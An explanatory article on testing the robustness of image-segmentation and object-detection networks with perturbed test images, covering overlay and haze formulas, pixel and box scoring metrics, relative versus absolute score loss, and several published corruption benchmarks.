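# Testing the robustness and generalisation of image-segmentation and detection networks with perturbed test images

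## How a perturbation test works and what its scores mean

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or tumour, to every pixel of an image, which divides the image into regions. A detection network draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and labels the object with a class. Carmakers, grid operators and hospitals use such networks. Their images are sometimes worse than those the developers used, because mud has hit the lens, fog has come down or the scanner has added noise.

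In a perturbation test, researchers take test images for which they already have the right answers, damage them on purpose, run the network again and measure how far its score falls. Any such deliberate change is called a perturbation. The result is often a single number, which is easy to read too much into because it depends on how the researchers damaged the images, whether the old answers still fit them, which score the researchers chose and what they compared it with.

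### What the networks output

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) describes the output of a segmentation network as a list of numbers for each pixel, one per class. The class with the highest number becomes the pixel's label. Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes used in much of this research, defines more than thirty classes, so a network that uses all of them produces that many numbers per pixel. A detection network instead returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The user discards boxes whose confidence is below a chosen level.

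Both types of network learn from labelled images. People make the labels by tracing outlines or drawing boxes by hand, or a graphics program produces them along with a rendered scene. These labels are the ground truth against which researchers score predictions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal parameters until its outputs come close to the ground truth on the training images. The developers then score the network on images they held back, usually from the same source. For example, in *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) trained on 2,975 Cityscapes images and scored the result on 500 other Cityscapes images.

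Such a score rests on the assumption that training and test images are independent draws from one distribution. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that hardly anyone can guarantee this once a network is in use, and performance degrades when the assumption fails. A high score on held-back Cityscapes images is good evidence of how a network will perform on similar images, but it says little about how the network will perform when the lens is dirty.

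### The procedure

The test itself has five steps.

1. Run the trained network on labelled test images and compute its score. This is the clean score.
2. Choose a perturbation and a severity, meaning its strength setting, and apply it to every test image.
3. Keep the ground truth as it was.
4. Run the same network, without retraining, on the perturbed images.
5. Score the new predictions against the old ground truth and compare the result with the clean score.

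Because the network, scenes and labels all stay fixed, the perturbation alone explains the change in score. In photographs taken in bad weather, the street, traffic and light change along with the weather, so its effect can't be isolated. Testers also can't set the intensity of real weather as they can with a synthetic perturbation. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) tested three segmentation networks on increasingly heavy synthetic rain. Scores generally fell as the rain got heavier, but how much depended on the network and the method of drawing the rain. The plot of score against rain intensity could show real rainy photographs only as a flat reference line, because nobody had recorded how hard it was raining.

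The simplest perturbations add something to each pixel. Klingner and colleagues write this as

x' = x + r(e)

where x is the original image, r is the added disturbance and e is its strength: the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. For Gaussian noise, the random speckle that an electronic sensor produces, e is simply the standard deviation of the noise. One of their networks kept 97.0% of its clean score at a strength of 2, 87.5% at 4, 61.4% at 8 and 28.0% at 16. The curve is almost flat at first and then drops steeply, so a test at one mild severity would have missed nearly everything of interest.

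Their design also shows how much a network's score depends on the way the disturbance is chosen. Noise of this type is a corruption, a perturbation that imitates ordinary image damage. Researchers choose corruptions without reference to the network under test, and many use a standard set of fifteen. An adversarial attack uses the network's own internals. The attack here changes every pixel value by exactly e, up or down, in whichever direction raises the network's error. At a strength of 4, the network kept 87.5% of its clean score under noise but 52.2% under the attack, although both disturbances had the same power. A good result under corruptions therefore doesn't guarantee a minimum score in the worst case.

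### Overlays, and when the old labels still hold

Many perturbations lay something over the image instead: a scratch, a sheet of rain, a pattern, a stray object. The usual formula is

x' = (1 − aM)x + aMo

and it applies pixel by pixel. Here x is the original pixel value and o is the value of the overlay at that spot. The mask M is 1 where the overlay lies and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at soft edges. The opacity a runs from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). Where M is 0, the pixel does not change. Where M and a are both 1, nothing of the original remains.

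At opacities between 0 and 1, the overlay reduces contrast. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have grey values of 200 and 100, and a uniform black overlay (value 0) covers them at an opacity of 0.3. Their values become 140 and 70, so the difference that makes an edge visible shrinks from 100 to 70. Any uniform overlay of that opacity shrinks the difference by the same 30%, whatever its colour. A textured overlay does further harm by adding edges that belong to no object in the scene.

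Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Occluded nuScenes*, used this blending to add scratches to images from nuScenes, a large set of driving recordings. They also blended water droplets into images they had first blurred, using opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three levels of severity. For dirt, they instead added scaled patches to the pixel values and clipped the sums to the permitted range. At a setting of 0.3, dirt lowered the structural similarity index, which compares the structure and contrast of two images, by 0.88, while water lowered it by 0.45, so equal severity settings for two perturbations need not mean equal damage.

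Kumar and colleagues left every nuScenes label unchanged. There is a good argument for this: a car behind a mud spot is still on the road, and the driving system still has to avoid it. But their dirt hides some regions completely. If the object lies wholly behind such a patch, no method could recover its outline from that one image, and the lost score then measures missing information more than any weakness of the network. (A vehicle with six cameras, radar and a laser scanner may still have the information from elsewhere, which is why the authors built the dataset.)

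The type of perturbation determines whether the original labels stay correct. Noise, blur and translucent overlays don't move the objects, so the labelled outlines stay correct as long as a person could still trace them. Rotating or stretching the image moves the objects, so the tester has to move the labels with them. Pasting in a solid foreign object makes the labels wrong for the pixels it covers, so the tester has to relabel those pixels or leave them out of the score.

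The condition about what a person could still trace can be tested. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change which does not affect a human's decision should not affect the network's either. To find the limit, they showed about 2,000 people car images under eight transformations. They measured the visible change as 1 minus visual information fidelity, an index of how much of the original's information survives, and set it to 0 for changes that are invisible or that improve the image. For artificial frost, they require that the network's accuracy not fall while the visible change is at most 0.84, and that its answers stay as consistent as a human's up to 0.91. The participants only had to recognise cars, though. Tracing a car's edge takes more detail, so the limits for segmentation are probably tighter.

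Perturbing images past the limit produces spurious failures, which would never arise in service. Less obviously, it also gives false reassurance, because every invalid image uses up testing time that could have exposed a real flaw. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that checks power-grid images for faults and wanted to know how its software would cope with Canadian snow. The company had photographs from South Korea and added the snow by computer. In one image the snow was so dense that even an expert could not have found a fault, and another had snowflakes in places that made no sense. Ghobari and colleagues trained a classifier on thirteen measures of image similarity to filter out invalid images, with a person deciding the doubtful ones, and reached an average accuracy of 97%.

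### Scoring pixels

For a given class, say car, each pixel falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a car pixel that the network labels as car. A false positive (FP) is a background pixel that it labels as car, a false negative (FN) is a car pixel that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is background that it leaves as background. The common scores are ratios of these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

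recall = TP / (TP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the predicted area that is correct, and recall is the share of the real object that the network found. Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the area shared by the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the total area they cover. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Medical researchers call it the Dice coefficient when they compute it on pixels. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes that they tend to prefer it, while computer-vision researchers prefer IoU.

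For a single mask the choice makes no difference to the ranking, because each score fixes the other. Write I for the intersection, which is TP, and U for the union, which is TP + FP + FN. The denominator of F1 is 2TP + FP + FN, and that equals U + I. So F1 = 2I / (U + I). Dividing top and bottom by U gives

F1 = 2IoU / (1 + IoU)

F1 is therefore always the larger of the two, except at 0 and 1, where they agree.

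For example, a network might find 900 pixels of a 1,000-pixel object in the clean image, miss 100 and wrongly add 100 background pixels. In the perturbed image, it might find 600, miss 400 and again add 100.

| Score | Clean | Perturbed | Loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 67% |
| IoU | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 67% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 78% |

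The damage is the same in every row, but IoU falls by a third and F1 by only about a fifth. Precision hardly changes because the network misses more of the object but adds few false positives. Pixel accuracy would be an even worse measure. In an image with a million pixels, it would fall only from 99.98% to 99.95%, because true negatives far outnumber all other pixels. None of the four scores in the table uses true negatives.

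For several classes, researchers compute the IoU of each class and take the mean:

mIoU = (1/C) × Σ TP_c / (TP_c + FP_c + FN_c)

where C is the number of classes and c runs over them. Klingner and colleagues, like many others, first add up the counts over all test images and only then divide. That detail matters a good deal, because large objects contribute most of the pixels. Pang and Zhao (2026), in *From Formulas to Protocols*, scored simulated predictions on 300 masks, some of which had their small components deleted. With pooled counts the IoU was 0.94. Averaging image by image gave 0.75. It gave 0.55 when a correctly empty prediction on an empty image counted as 0 instead of 1, a case in which the formula itself yields only 0/0. In a perturbation test, pooling can hide the loss of distant pedestrians behind well-segmented road. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*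 (2024) makes this complaint about tests with adversarial attacks, where the usual pooled mIoU conceals failures on small objects.

The formula that converts IoU to F1 is also no longer exact once scores are averaged. If one image has an IoU of 1 and another of 0.2, the mean IoU is 0.6, which the formula converts to an F1 of 0.75, but the mean of the two F1 scores is 0.67. Converting a published average from one scale to the other is therefore only approximate, as Pang and Zhao warn, unless the researchers pooled the counts first.

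Counting pixels also discards their position. Cheng and colleagues compare three images that each have five wrong pixels and so get the same pixel-level score. The wrong pixels are scattered in the first image, clumped together in the second, and clumped directly in the vehicle's path in the third. They argue that scattered errors along the edge of a car are mostly harmless, unlike a solid clump in the vehicle's path.

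When a network outputs a confidence at each pixel, the evaluator also has to choose the cut-off above which a pixel counts as object. In one of Pang and Zhao's simulations, the predictions had roughly the right shape but low confidence. Their IoU was 0.79 at a cut-off of 0.25, 0.38 at 0.5 and zero at 0.75. A perturbation that only lowers a network's confidence can therefore greatly reduce the score at one cut-off and barely change it at another.

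The ROC area avoids the choice by trying every cut-off. At each one it takes the true-positive rate, which is recall, and the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN). These pairs trace a curve, and the score is the area beneath it:

ROC area = ∫ (true-positive rate) d(false-positive rate)

Perfect separation of object from background gives an ROC area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The area depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would not change if a perturbation halved every confidence in the image, although a system with a fixed cut-off might stop finding anything. The formula includes true negatives, which makes performance look better than it is when objects are rare.

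### Scoring boxes

Detection needs an extra step before anything is counted, which is to decide whether each predicted box matches a labelled object. The test is again IoU, now between the predicted box and the labelled one. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual routine. A box qualifies as a match if its class is right and its IoU with the labelled box exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5. Each object can be matched to at most one box. If several qualify, the one with the largest overlap is the true positive and the others are false positives. An object without a matching box is a false negative.

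With a hard IoU threshold, a small shift in a predicted box can change the score sharply. Suppose the labelled box around a car is 100 pixels wide, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 32 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share a strip 68 pixels wide and together span 132 pixels, so the IoU is 0.52 and the prediction counts as a hit. If blur then shifts the predicted box another 3 pixels to the right, the overlap falls to 65 pixels, the span grows to 135 and the IoU drops to 0.48. The prediction now counts as a false alarm, and the car counts as a miss because no other prediction matches it. The shift has removed one true positive and added two errors, although the detector still reports a car in nearly the same place.

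The opposite happens too. A box can deteriorate from an IoU of 0.97 to 0.57 and cost nothing at all.

Average precision (AP) takes these hits and misses and sweeps over the confidence level. The evaluator collects all boxes of one class from the whole test set, sorts them by falling confidence and recomputes precision and recall after each box. It then smooths the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows, and takes the area underneath:

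AP = ∫ precision d(recall)

Consider a test set with three cars, for which the detector returns four boxes. In order of confidence, they are a hit, a false alarm, a hit and another hit. Precision after each box is 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and recall is 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After smoothing, precision is 1 over the first third of the recall axis and 3/4 over the rest, so AP is 0.83. If the third box's overlap with its car falls from 0.52 to 0.48, that box becomes a false alarm. Recall then stops at 2/3, smoothed precision is 1, 1/2 and 0 over the three thirds of the recall axis, and AP falls to 0.50. In a real test set with thousands of objects, one such change barely affects AP, but a blur that slightly shifts many borderline boxes can lower it sharply even if the detector misses no additional objects.

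For this reason many researchers follow the convention of COCO, a widely used detection benchmark, and average AP over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The box that slips from 0.52 to 0.48 then fails one more threshold, and the box that drops from 0.97 to 0.57 fails eight more. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) explains that AP at 0.5 measures whether a detector roughly finds the objects, while the averaged version also measures how precisely it places them. A perturbation can lower one score far more than the other. The name AP can refer to either version, as can mAP, the mean of AP over classes.

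### Robustness and generalisation

Robustness is how well a network keeps its clean score when the same test images are perturbed. Generalisation is how well it scores on images from places, cameras or conditions that its training data did not contain. A network can do well on one and poorly on the other, and Klingner and colleagues tested both. In their generalisation example, a basic segmentation network trained only on Cityscapes reached an mIoU of 63.5% on Cityscapes but 43.0% on KITTI, a separate set of driving recordings. The network lost about a third of its score because the images were different, even though they had no added noise or blur.

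The authors then trained further networks that also learned to estimate depth from unlabelled KITTI video, with different weights on the two tasks. Two of these networks had the same clean score on Cityscapes, 67.4%, but one scored 49.6% on KITTI and the other 34.7%. Robustness on Cityscapes did not track the KITTI score either. The added depth training made the networks more robust on Cityscapes almost regardless of the weighting, while on KITTI both the score and the robustness improved only with a well-chosen weight. These networks had seen KITTI video during training, though without segmentation labels, so the comparison is not a pure test of unfamiliar images. It is still a reason not to infer generalisation from robustness, or robustness from generalisation.

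Usage in the literature is inconsistent. According to *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), the two concepts "need to be distinguished", whereas *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) counts the drop in accuracy on corrupted images as a generalisation gap. It computes that gap in two ways, from training accuracy to accuracy on corrupted test images, and from accuracy on clean test images to accuracy on corrupted ones. Only the second is a loss of robustness in the sense above. The first also includes any drop between training and clean test images.

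### Absolute and relative loss

There remains the question of how to express the drop. The absolute loss is the clean score minus the perturbed score, in points. The relative measure is a ratio, which Klingner and colleagues call Q:

Q = mIoU on perturbed images / mIoU on clean images

They prefer the ratio for comparing networks because the networks may start from different clean scores. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, occlusion lowered a vehicle-segmentation network's IoU from 47.4 to 34.3 and a map-segmentation network's mIoU from 70.9 to 60.1. The losses look similar in points, at 13.1 and 10.8, but they are 27.6% and 15.2% of the clean scores. A detection network in the same study lost 14.1% of its AP, but AP is a different scale, so ranking that loss against those of the segmentation networks would mean little. Even IoU and F1 give different percentage losses for the same mask.

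The ratio can make a network with a low clean score look robust. Suppose one network falls from 80 to 60 under fog and another from 50 to 40. The weaker network is more robust by either measure, since it loses 10 points rather than 20 and keeps 80% of its score rather than 75%. But the stronger network still scores higher in fog and would be the better choice for driving in it. A network that labelled every pixel as road, whatever the image showed, would have a Q of exactly 1. Readers who have both the clean and the perturbed score can calculate either loss and spot such cases, which they can't do from the ratio alone.

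## Person detection in blur and haze

*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018), an early perturbation test from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), measured how well several leading person detectors found people in degraded test images. One of its measures is the number of extra false alarms an operator has to accept to keep detecting the same person. This is easier to relate to a working machine than the share of its clean-image score that a detector keeps.

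Philip Koopman, one of the authors, works on the safety of self-driving vehicles. His slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018) give an example that explains why he wanted such tests. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of surprise on the road and a vehicle meets each one once in 100 billion miles. The vehicle then meets a surprise every million miles on average. A billion miles of test driving would reveal about 1,000 kinds, or 1%, and fixing them all would lengthen the average interval between surprises only to 1.01 million miles. A program, by contrast, can add haze to thousands of stored images in an afternoon, but it only produces conditions that somebody has thought of.

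In his blog post about the study, *Putting image manipulations in context* (2018), Koopman stressed that plain blur or haze can defeat a detector without an adversarial attack. In a 2019 keynote, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, he presented Hologram, a tool that injects modest noise to find such weaknesses.

*Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) examines detectors on degraded video and treats robustness as two quantities, accuracy and the stability of that accuracy as the video gets worse. It also lists the average height of the people in several test collections, which ranges from 51 pixels in one to 254 in another. A blur 5 pixels wide covers about a tenth of a typical person's height in the first collection and about a fiftieth in the second, so a blur setting in pixels is hard to interpret without knowing how tall the people are in the image.

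### Haze that thickens with distance

Most simple perturbations need only the image, but Pezzementi and colleagues also used stereo data for two of theirs, haze and defocus. Stereo data consists of pairs of images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one, so software can calculate an object's distance from its shift.

Distance matters because haze acts on light along its whole path to the camera. The usual equation is

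I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−bd)

Here J is the pixel value in clear air and I is its value in haze. A is the airlight, the brightness of the haze, and d is the distance to the object. The coefficient b sets the density of the haze, and t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. For the physics, *Into the Fog* (2024), a study of tracking in simulated fog, cites Harald Koschmieder's 1924 theory of horizontal visibility.

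With b = 0.02 per metre, t is exp(−0.2) at 10 m, so 82% of the light gets through. At 50 m, t is exp(−1), or 37%. Meteorologists would call this fog, because t falls to 5% at 150 m and they define fog as conditions where this happens within a kilometre. In the overlay formula, haze is a layer of colour A with opacity 1 − t, which rises with distance, whereas a uniform grey layer has the same opacity everywhere.

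The table follows two neighbouring pixels on one object, with values of 200 and 100 in clear air. Their difference of 100 is the contrast available to the detector. The uniform layer has an opacity of 0.41, so its average contrast loss over the two distances, 10 m and 50 m, is the same as that of the haze.

| Distance | Light that survives the haze | Difference in haze | Difference under the uniform layer |
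|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 82 | 59 |
| 25 m | 61% | 61 | 59 |
| 50 m | 37% | 37 | 59 |
| 100 m | 14% | 14 | 59 |

A uniform grey layer hides near people more than real haze does, and distant people less. A test that uses one therefore understates the effect of haze on distant people, who are already the hardest to detect because they appear smaller in the image.

Outlines behave differently because a person and the background behind them are at different distances. With an airlight of 220, haze of the same density brightens a darkly dressed person at 10 m from 60 to 89 and the trees behind them at 50 m from 100 to 176. The difference along the outline grows from 40 to 87, so the person stands out more. If the person wears pale clothes (value 200) instead, the difference shrinks from 100 to 28. A uniform layer of haze reduces the contrast in both cases.

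The haze simulation depends on accurate distance estimates. In an earlier project, *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) filmed people in orchards with two cameras 20 cm apart. If such cameras have a focal length of 800 pixels, an object at 10 m shifts by 16 pixels between the two images, and one at 50 m shifts by 3.2 pixels. An error of up to half a pixel in the measured shift would place the nearer object between 9.7 and 10.3 m, which hardly changes the simulated haze. The same error would place the farther object between 43 and 59 m, and the share of its light that gets through the haze would be calculated as 31% to 42% instead of 37%.

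*HazyDet* (2024) describes a detector for drone images that learns from depth maps, which record the distance at each pixel. Adding noise to these maps during training made the detector perform worse, particularly at high noise levels.

Defocus also depends on distance, though in another way. An ordinary blur filter smooths the whole image equally, while a real lens keeps objects at one distance sharp. For a simple lens focused at distance s, the width of the blur on an object at distance d is roughly proportional to

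|1/s − 1/d|

If the lens is focused at 10 m, the expression gives 0.10 for an object at 5 m, 0.05 at 20 m and 0.08 at 50 m. The nearest object is the most blurred, whereas in haze it would be the clearest.

### Counting false alarms per image

The false-positive rate on an ordinary ROC curve depends on a count of true negatives. Pixels can be counted this way because every background pixel is a possible true negative. But a detector could draw a practically unlimited number of boxes around patches of grass, so its true negatives can't be counted. Evaluators therefore plot the share of people found against the number of false positives per image. In the orchard study, Pezzementi and colleagues noted that the detections a network should not make vastly outnumber the people, even before anyone adds images without people.

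The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic. For its orchard benchmark, NREC's *Human Detection and Tracking in Agriculture* averages the detection rate over false-positive rates from one per 1,000 images to one per 10. The orchard cameras took 7.5 images a second, or 27,000 an hour, so this range is 27 to 2,700 false positives an hour. At the upper end, a tractor that braked for every false positive would get little work done, although many would be the same bush in consecutive images.

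Varying the detector's confidence threshold produces the curve. Suppose that a detector produces one false positive per 10,000 images with its threshold at 0.90, and one per image at 0.30. It detects a woman with a confidence of 0.92 in the clean image, but only 0.31 in haze. The detector still draws the box in the right place, but the system discards it because 0.31 is below 0.90. The operator can recover the box by lowering the threshold to 0.30, but at 27,000 images an hour, this would raise the number of false positives from about three an hour to 27,000.

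Pezzementi and colleagues measured how much the false-positive rate must rise for a detector to keep finding a particular person after the image is perturbed. One figure in *Putting image manipulations in context* shows photographs with the labelled person, the detector's box before and after the perturbation, the confidence of each box, and the false-positive rate when the detection threshold is set to that confidence. The detector is MS-CNN, a 2016 network that proposes possible objects at several scales and performed very well on city pedestrians. Under moderate blur and haze, the false-positive rate needed to keep detecting the person rose by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

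These images were chosen because they show the largest changes for MS-CNN, and a typical person in the test images may have been affected far less. With any detector, the worst example found gets worse as the tester searches more images. Still, the examples show that moderate blur or haze can make a detectable person almost undetectable, which is reason enough to worry about a machine working among people. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing the ROC curves for the whole test set. At a fixed false-positive rate, the vertical gap between the clean and perturbed curves is the drop in the share of people detected.

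The factor also depends on the starting false-positive rate. At high thresholds, false positives are so rare that a small fall in confidence can multiply them. In a test set of 20,000 images, the lowest measurable rate above zero is one false positive in 20,000 images, and five orders of magnitude above that is five per image. A rise from one in 20,000 images to one in 20 is three orders of magnitude, yet the higher rate might be tolerable in a machine that only sounds a warning.

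Sometimes no change to the confidence threshold will recover a missed person. In *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026), a drone's detection confidence on colour images in fog fell to 0.00 at 7 to 12 m. Confidence on its depth images stayed at 0.80 to 0.91 at the same range, so the person could still be detected by using depth images instead.

The 2018 study also claims that performance in some cases "drops catastrophically in response to barely perceptible changes". This claim is separate from the examples above, which used moderate blur and haze, and it is hard to judge without a definition of "barely perceptible". In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) pointed out that there was still no systematic basis for the range of image changes considered small.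 The experiments on how much change people tolerate when recognising cars followed in 2022.

### Predicting the effect without depth

Most labelled image datasets lack the stereo data needed to apply depth-based haze and defocus. According to Pezzementi and colleagues, testers can in some cases predict a detector's robustness to these perturbations without depth information.

The haze equation suggests why this might work. A standing person is at nearly one distance from the camera, so t is almost constant across their body, and depth-based haze has the same effect there as a uniform layer with an opacity of 1 − t. For someone 50 m away in the haze described above, the opacity is 0.63. A tester who knows how the detector performs under uniform layers of many opacities could estimate the person's distance from their height in the image, then look up the result for the corresponding opacity.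 The same method applies to defocus, since the blur width is also nearly constant across the person.

The shortcut of predicting from uniform layers is likely to fail where the detector relies on the surroundings. Haze increased the contrast along the outline of the dark figure in front of the trees, whereas a uniform layer would have reduced it, so the prediction would be too pessimistic there. It could also be too pessimistic for a sharp person in front of a blurred background. The claim therefore needs the qualifier "in some cases".

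Plain blur could also predict defocus in a weaker sense, if the detectors that cope best with plain blur also cope best with defocus. This would help a buyer choose between detectors, but it would not show how many people the chosen detector misses at 50 m, which a safety engineer needs to know. A comparison of several detectors is also weak evidence that the two rankings would agree for new detectors.

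### Haze in a current toolkit

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), a software library, includes a haze function, so testers no longer have to write their own. The function takes a strength factor, a sky colour and an optional depth map with values from 0 to 1. It can produce the depth-based haze of 2018, but if the user supplies no map, it treats the whole scene as equally distant and adds a uniform layer. If the user supplies no sky colour either, the function uses the average colour of the image, which only reduces the contrast.

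The NRTK tutorial *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* runs a small version of YOLOv11, a widely used detector, on one aerial street photograph at 30 haze strengths from 0 to 4. The mean average precision, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, falls almost in a straight line and reaches zero at a haze strength of about 2.5. The tutorial attributes the slow decline for cars to their position near the bottom of the picture, where a depth map would make the haze thinner. But the code that produces the scores passes only the haze strength and no depth map, although the example pictures earlier in the tutorial use one.

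If the factor takes the place of b in the haze equation, a factor of 2.5 leaves a flat scene with exp(−2.5), or 8%, of its contrast everywhere. The tutorial's depth map runs from 1.0 at the top of the picture to 0.2 at the bottom. With that map, the top would still keep 8% of its contrast but the bottom would keep 61%, and the detector might well have kept finding the nearest cars.

Medium-sized objects withstood the haze much better than those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Distance-dependent haze can't explain this, because without the map, the scored images lost the same share of contrast everywhere. Small objects seem to be affected more by the same loss of contrast, and real haze would also remove more contrast from those that are small because they are far away.

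Instead of human-made ground truth, the tutorial uses the detector's own output on the clean photograph: 5 people, 15 cars, 2 trucks and a motorcycle. The clean score is 1.0 by construction, and the detector is never penalised for objects it missed in that photograph. Because the score is a mean over four classes, losing the one motorcycle lowers it by 0.25, as much as losing all 15 cars. The scores are adequate for demonstrating the software but provide little evidence of how well YOLOv11 performs in haze.

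RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026), in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, call field data the gold standard and use synthetic perturbations to find where a model is most fragile. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* advises users to check results on operational data before deciding what to deploy, even when one model beats another at every perturbation strength. For haze, that means testing on photographs taken in real fog, which may not match synthetic haze.

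## Detecting objects under fifteen standard corruptions

Two detectors' scores in haze are comparable only if the testers used the same images and the same haze. A group at the University of Tübingen (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) therefore published a fixed set of perturbations that anyone can apply. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* applied fifteen corruptions at five severities to three well-known collections of test images, giving 75 conditions per collection. The detectors tested kept between 31% and 65% of their scores on clean images. Many later studies copied the design and its method of reducing the 75 scores to one.

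### The images and the corruptions

The three image collections are PASCAL VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs, and Cityscapes. The corrupted versions are called Pascal-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a similar test that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made for networks that classify whole images. ImageNet-C's programs were written for square colour images of a fixed size, so Michaelis and colleagues rewrote them for images of any shape.

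| Group | Test corruptions | Kept for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Shot noise imitates a sensor that receives too little light, and impulse noise makes scattered pixel values fully dark or fully bright. Spatter imitates drops of water or mud on the lens. Developers may use the four corruptions in the last column while still adjusting a network.

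The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the original corruption functions, with the five severity settings for each. The functions use pixel values from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise adds a random number to every value and clips the result to that range. Its standard deviation is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5, or about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Klingner and colleagues tested standard deviations only up to 16 on that scale, where their segmentation network had already lost nearly three quarters of its score on clean images, so even the mildest noise in this set is strong.

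The contrast corruption pulls every pixel towards the average colour of the image:

x' = m + k(x − m)

Here m is the average and k falls from 0.4 at severity 1 to 0.05 at severity 5. Two neighbouring pixels with values of 200 and 100 end up 40 apart at severity 1 and 5 apart at severity 5. NRTK's haze function has the same effect when the user supplies neither a depth map nor a sky colour.

Fog is a little more elaborate. The program generates a random cloud pattern p with values from 0 to 1, adds it to the image with weight c, and scales the sum back down. For an image whose brightest value is 1, this gives

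x' = (x + cp) / (1 + c)

With a = c / (1 + c), the formula becomes x' = (1 − a)x + ap, which is an ordinary overlay on the whole picture with opacity a. The weights of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3 give opacities of 60%, 67%, 71%, 71% and 75%. Between severities 3 and 4, only the texture of the cloud changes, becoming rougher. The opacity does not depend on distance, so this fog hides a pedestrian at 5 m as thoroughly as one at 100 m.

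Zoom blur smears objects past the edges of their labelled boxes. It averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, up to 30% larger at severity 5, which spreads everything away from the centre outwards. Suppose a car stretches from 250 to 350 pixels to the right of the centre. Its smear reaches from 250 to 455, but the labelled box still ends at 350. A detector that draws its box around the whole smear gets an IoU of at most 100/205, or 0.49, and the evaluator counts a false alarm and a miss. The far end of the smear is faint, so a detector may well draw a tighter box, but part of the drop in accuracy under zoom blur probably still comes from the labels. Elastic distortion also shifts the contents of the image without moving the boxes.

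### Two summary scores

Michaelis and colleagues summarise the 75 results in two numbers. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages the score over the severities of each corruption, and then over the corruptions:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

P(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s. For PASCAL VOC it is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and for COCO and Cityscapes it is the stricter average over ten thresholds. Relative performance under corruption (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

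rPC = mPC / P(clean)

This is the ratio Q from the segmentation tests, with AP in place of mIoU. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, and the other two scores should be reported alongside it.

The standard example is Faster R-CNN, a detector from 2015 that first proposes regions and then classifies them. Its backbone, the part that turns the image into features, was ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers. On COCO its AP fell from 36.3 to 18.2, an rPC of about 50%. A Faster R-CNN trained for Cityscapes fell from 36.4 to 12.2, an rPC of 33%. A suggested reason for the larger drop is that Cityscapes has many small objects. On PASCAL VOC the detector fell from 80.5 to 48.6, an rPC of 60%. The PASCAL score is less sensitive than the COCO score to misplaced boxes, so the higher rPC doesn't show that PASCAL images are much easier to recognise through noise and blur.

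### A fixed loss and a rising ratio

Hybrid Task Cascade, the best detector in the 2019 study, fell from 50.6 to 32.7 on COCO when the images were corrupted. The basic Faster R-CNN lost almost the same number of points. Hybrid Task Cascade looks much more robust only in rPC, the percentage of its clean score that a detector keeps, which was 65% compared with 50% for Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
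|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

If corruption takes away a fixed number of points L, then

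rPC = (P − L) / P = 1 − L/P

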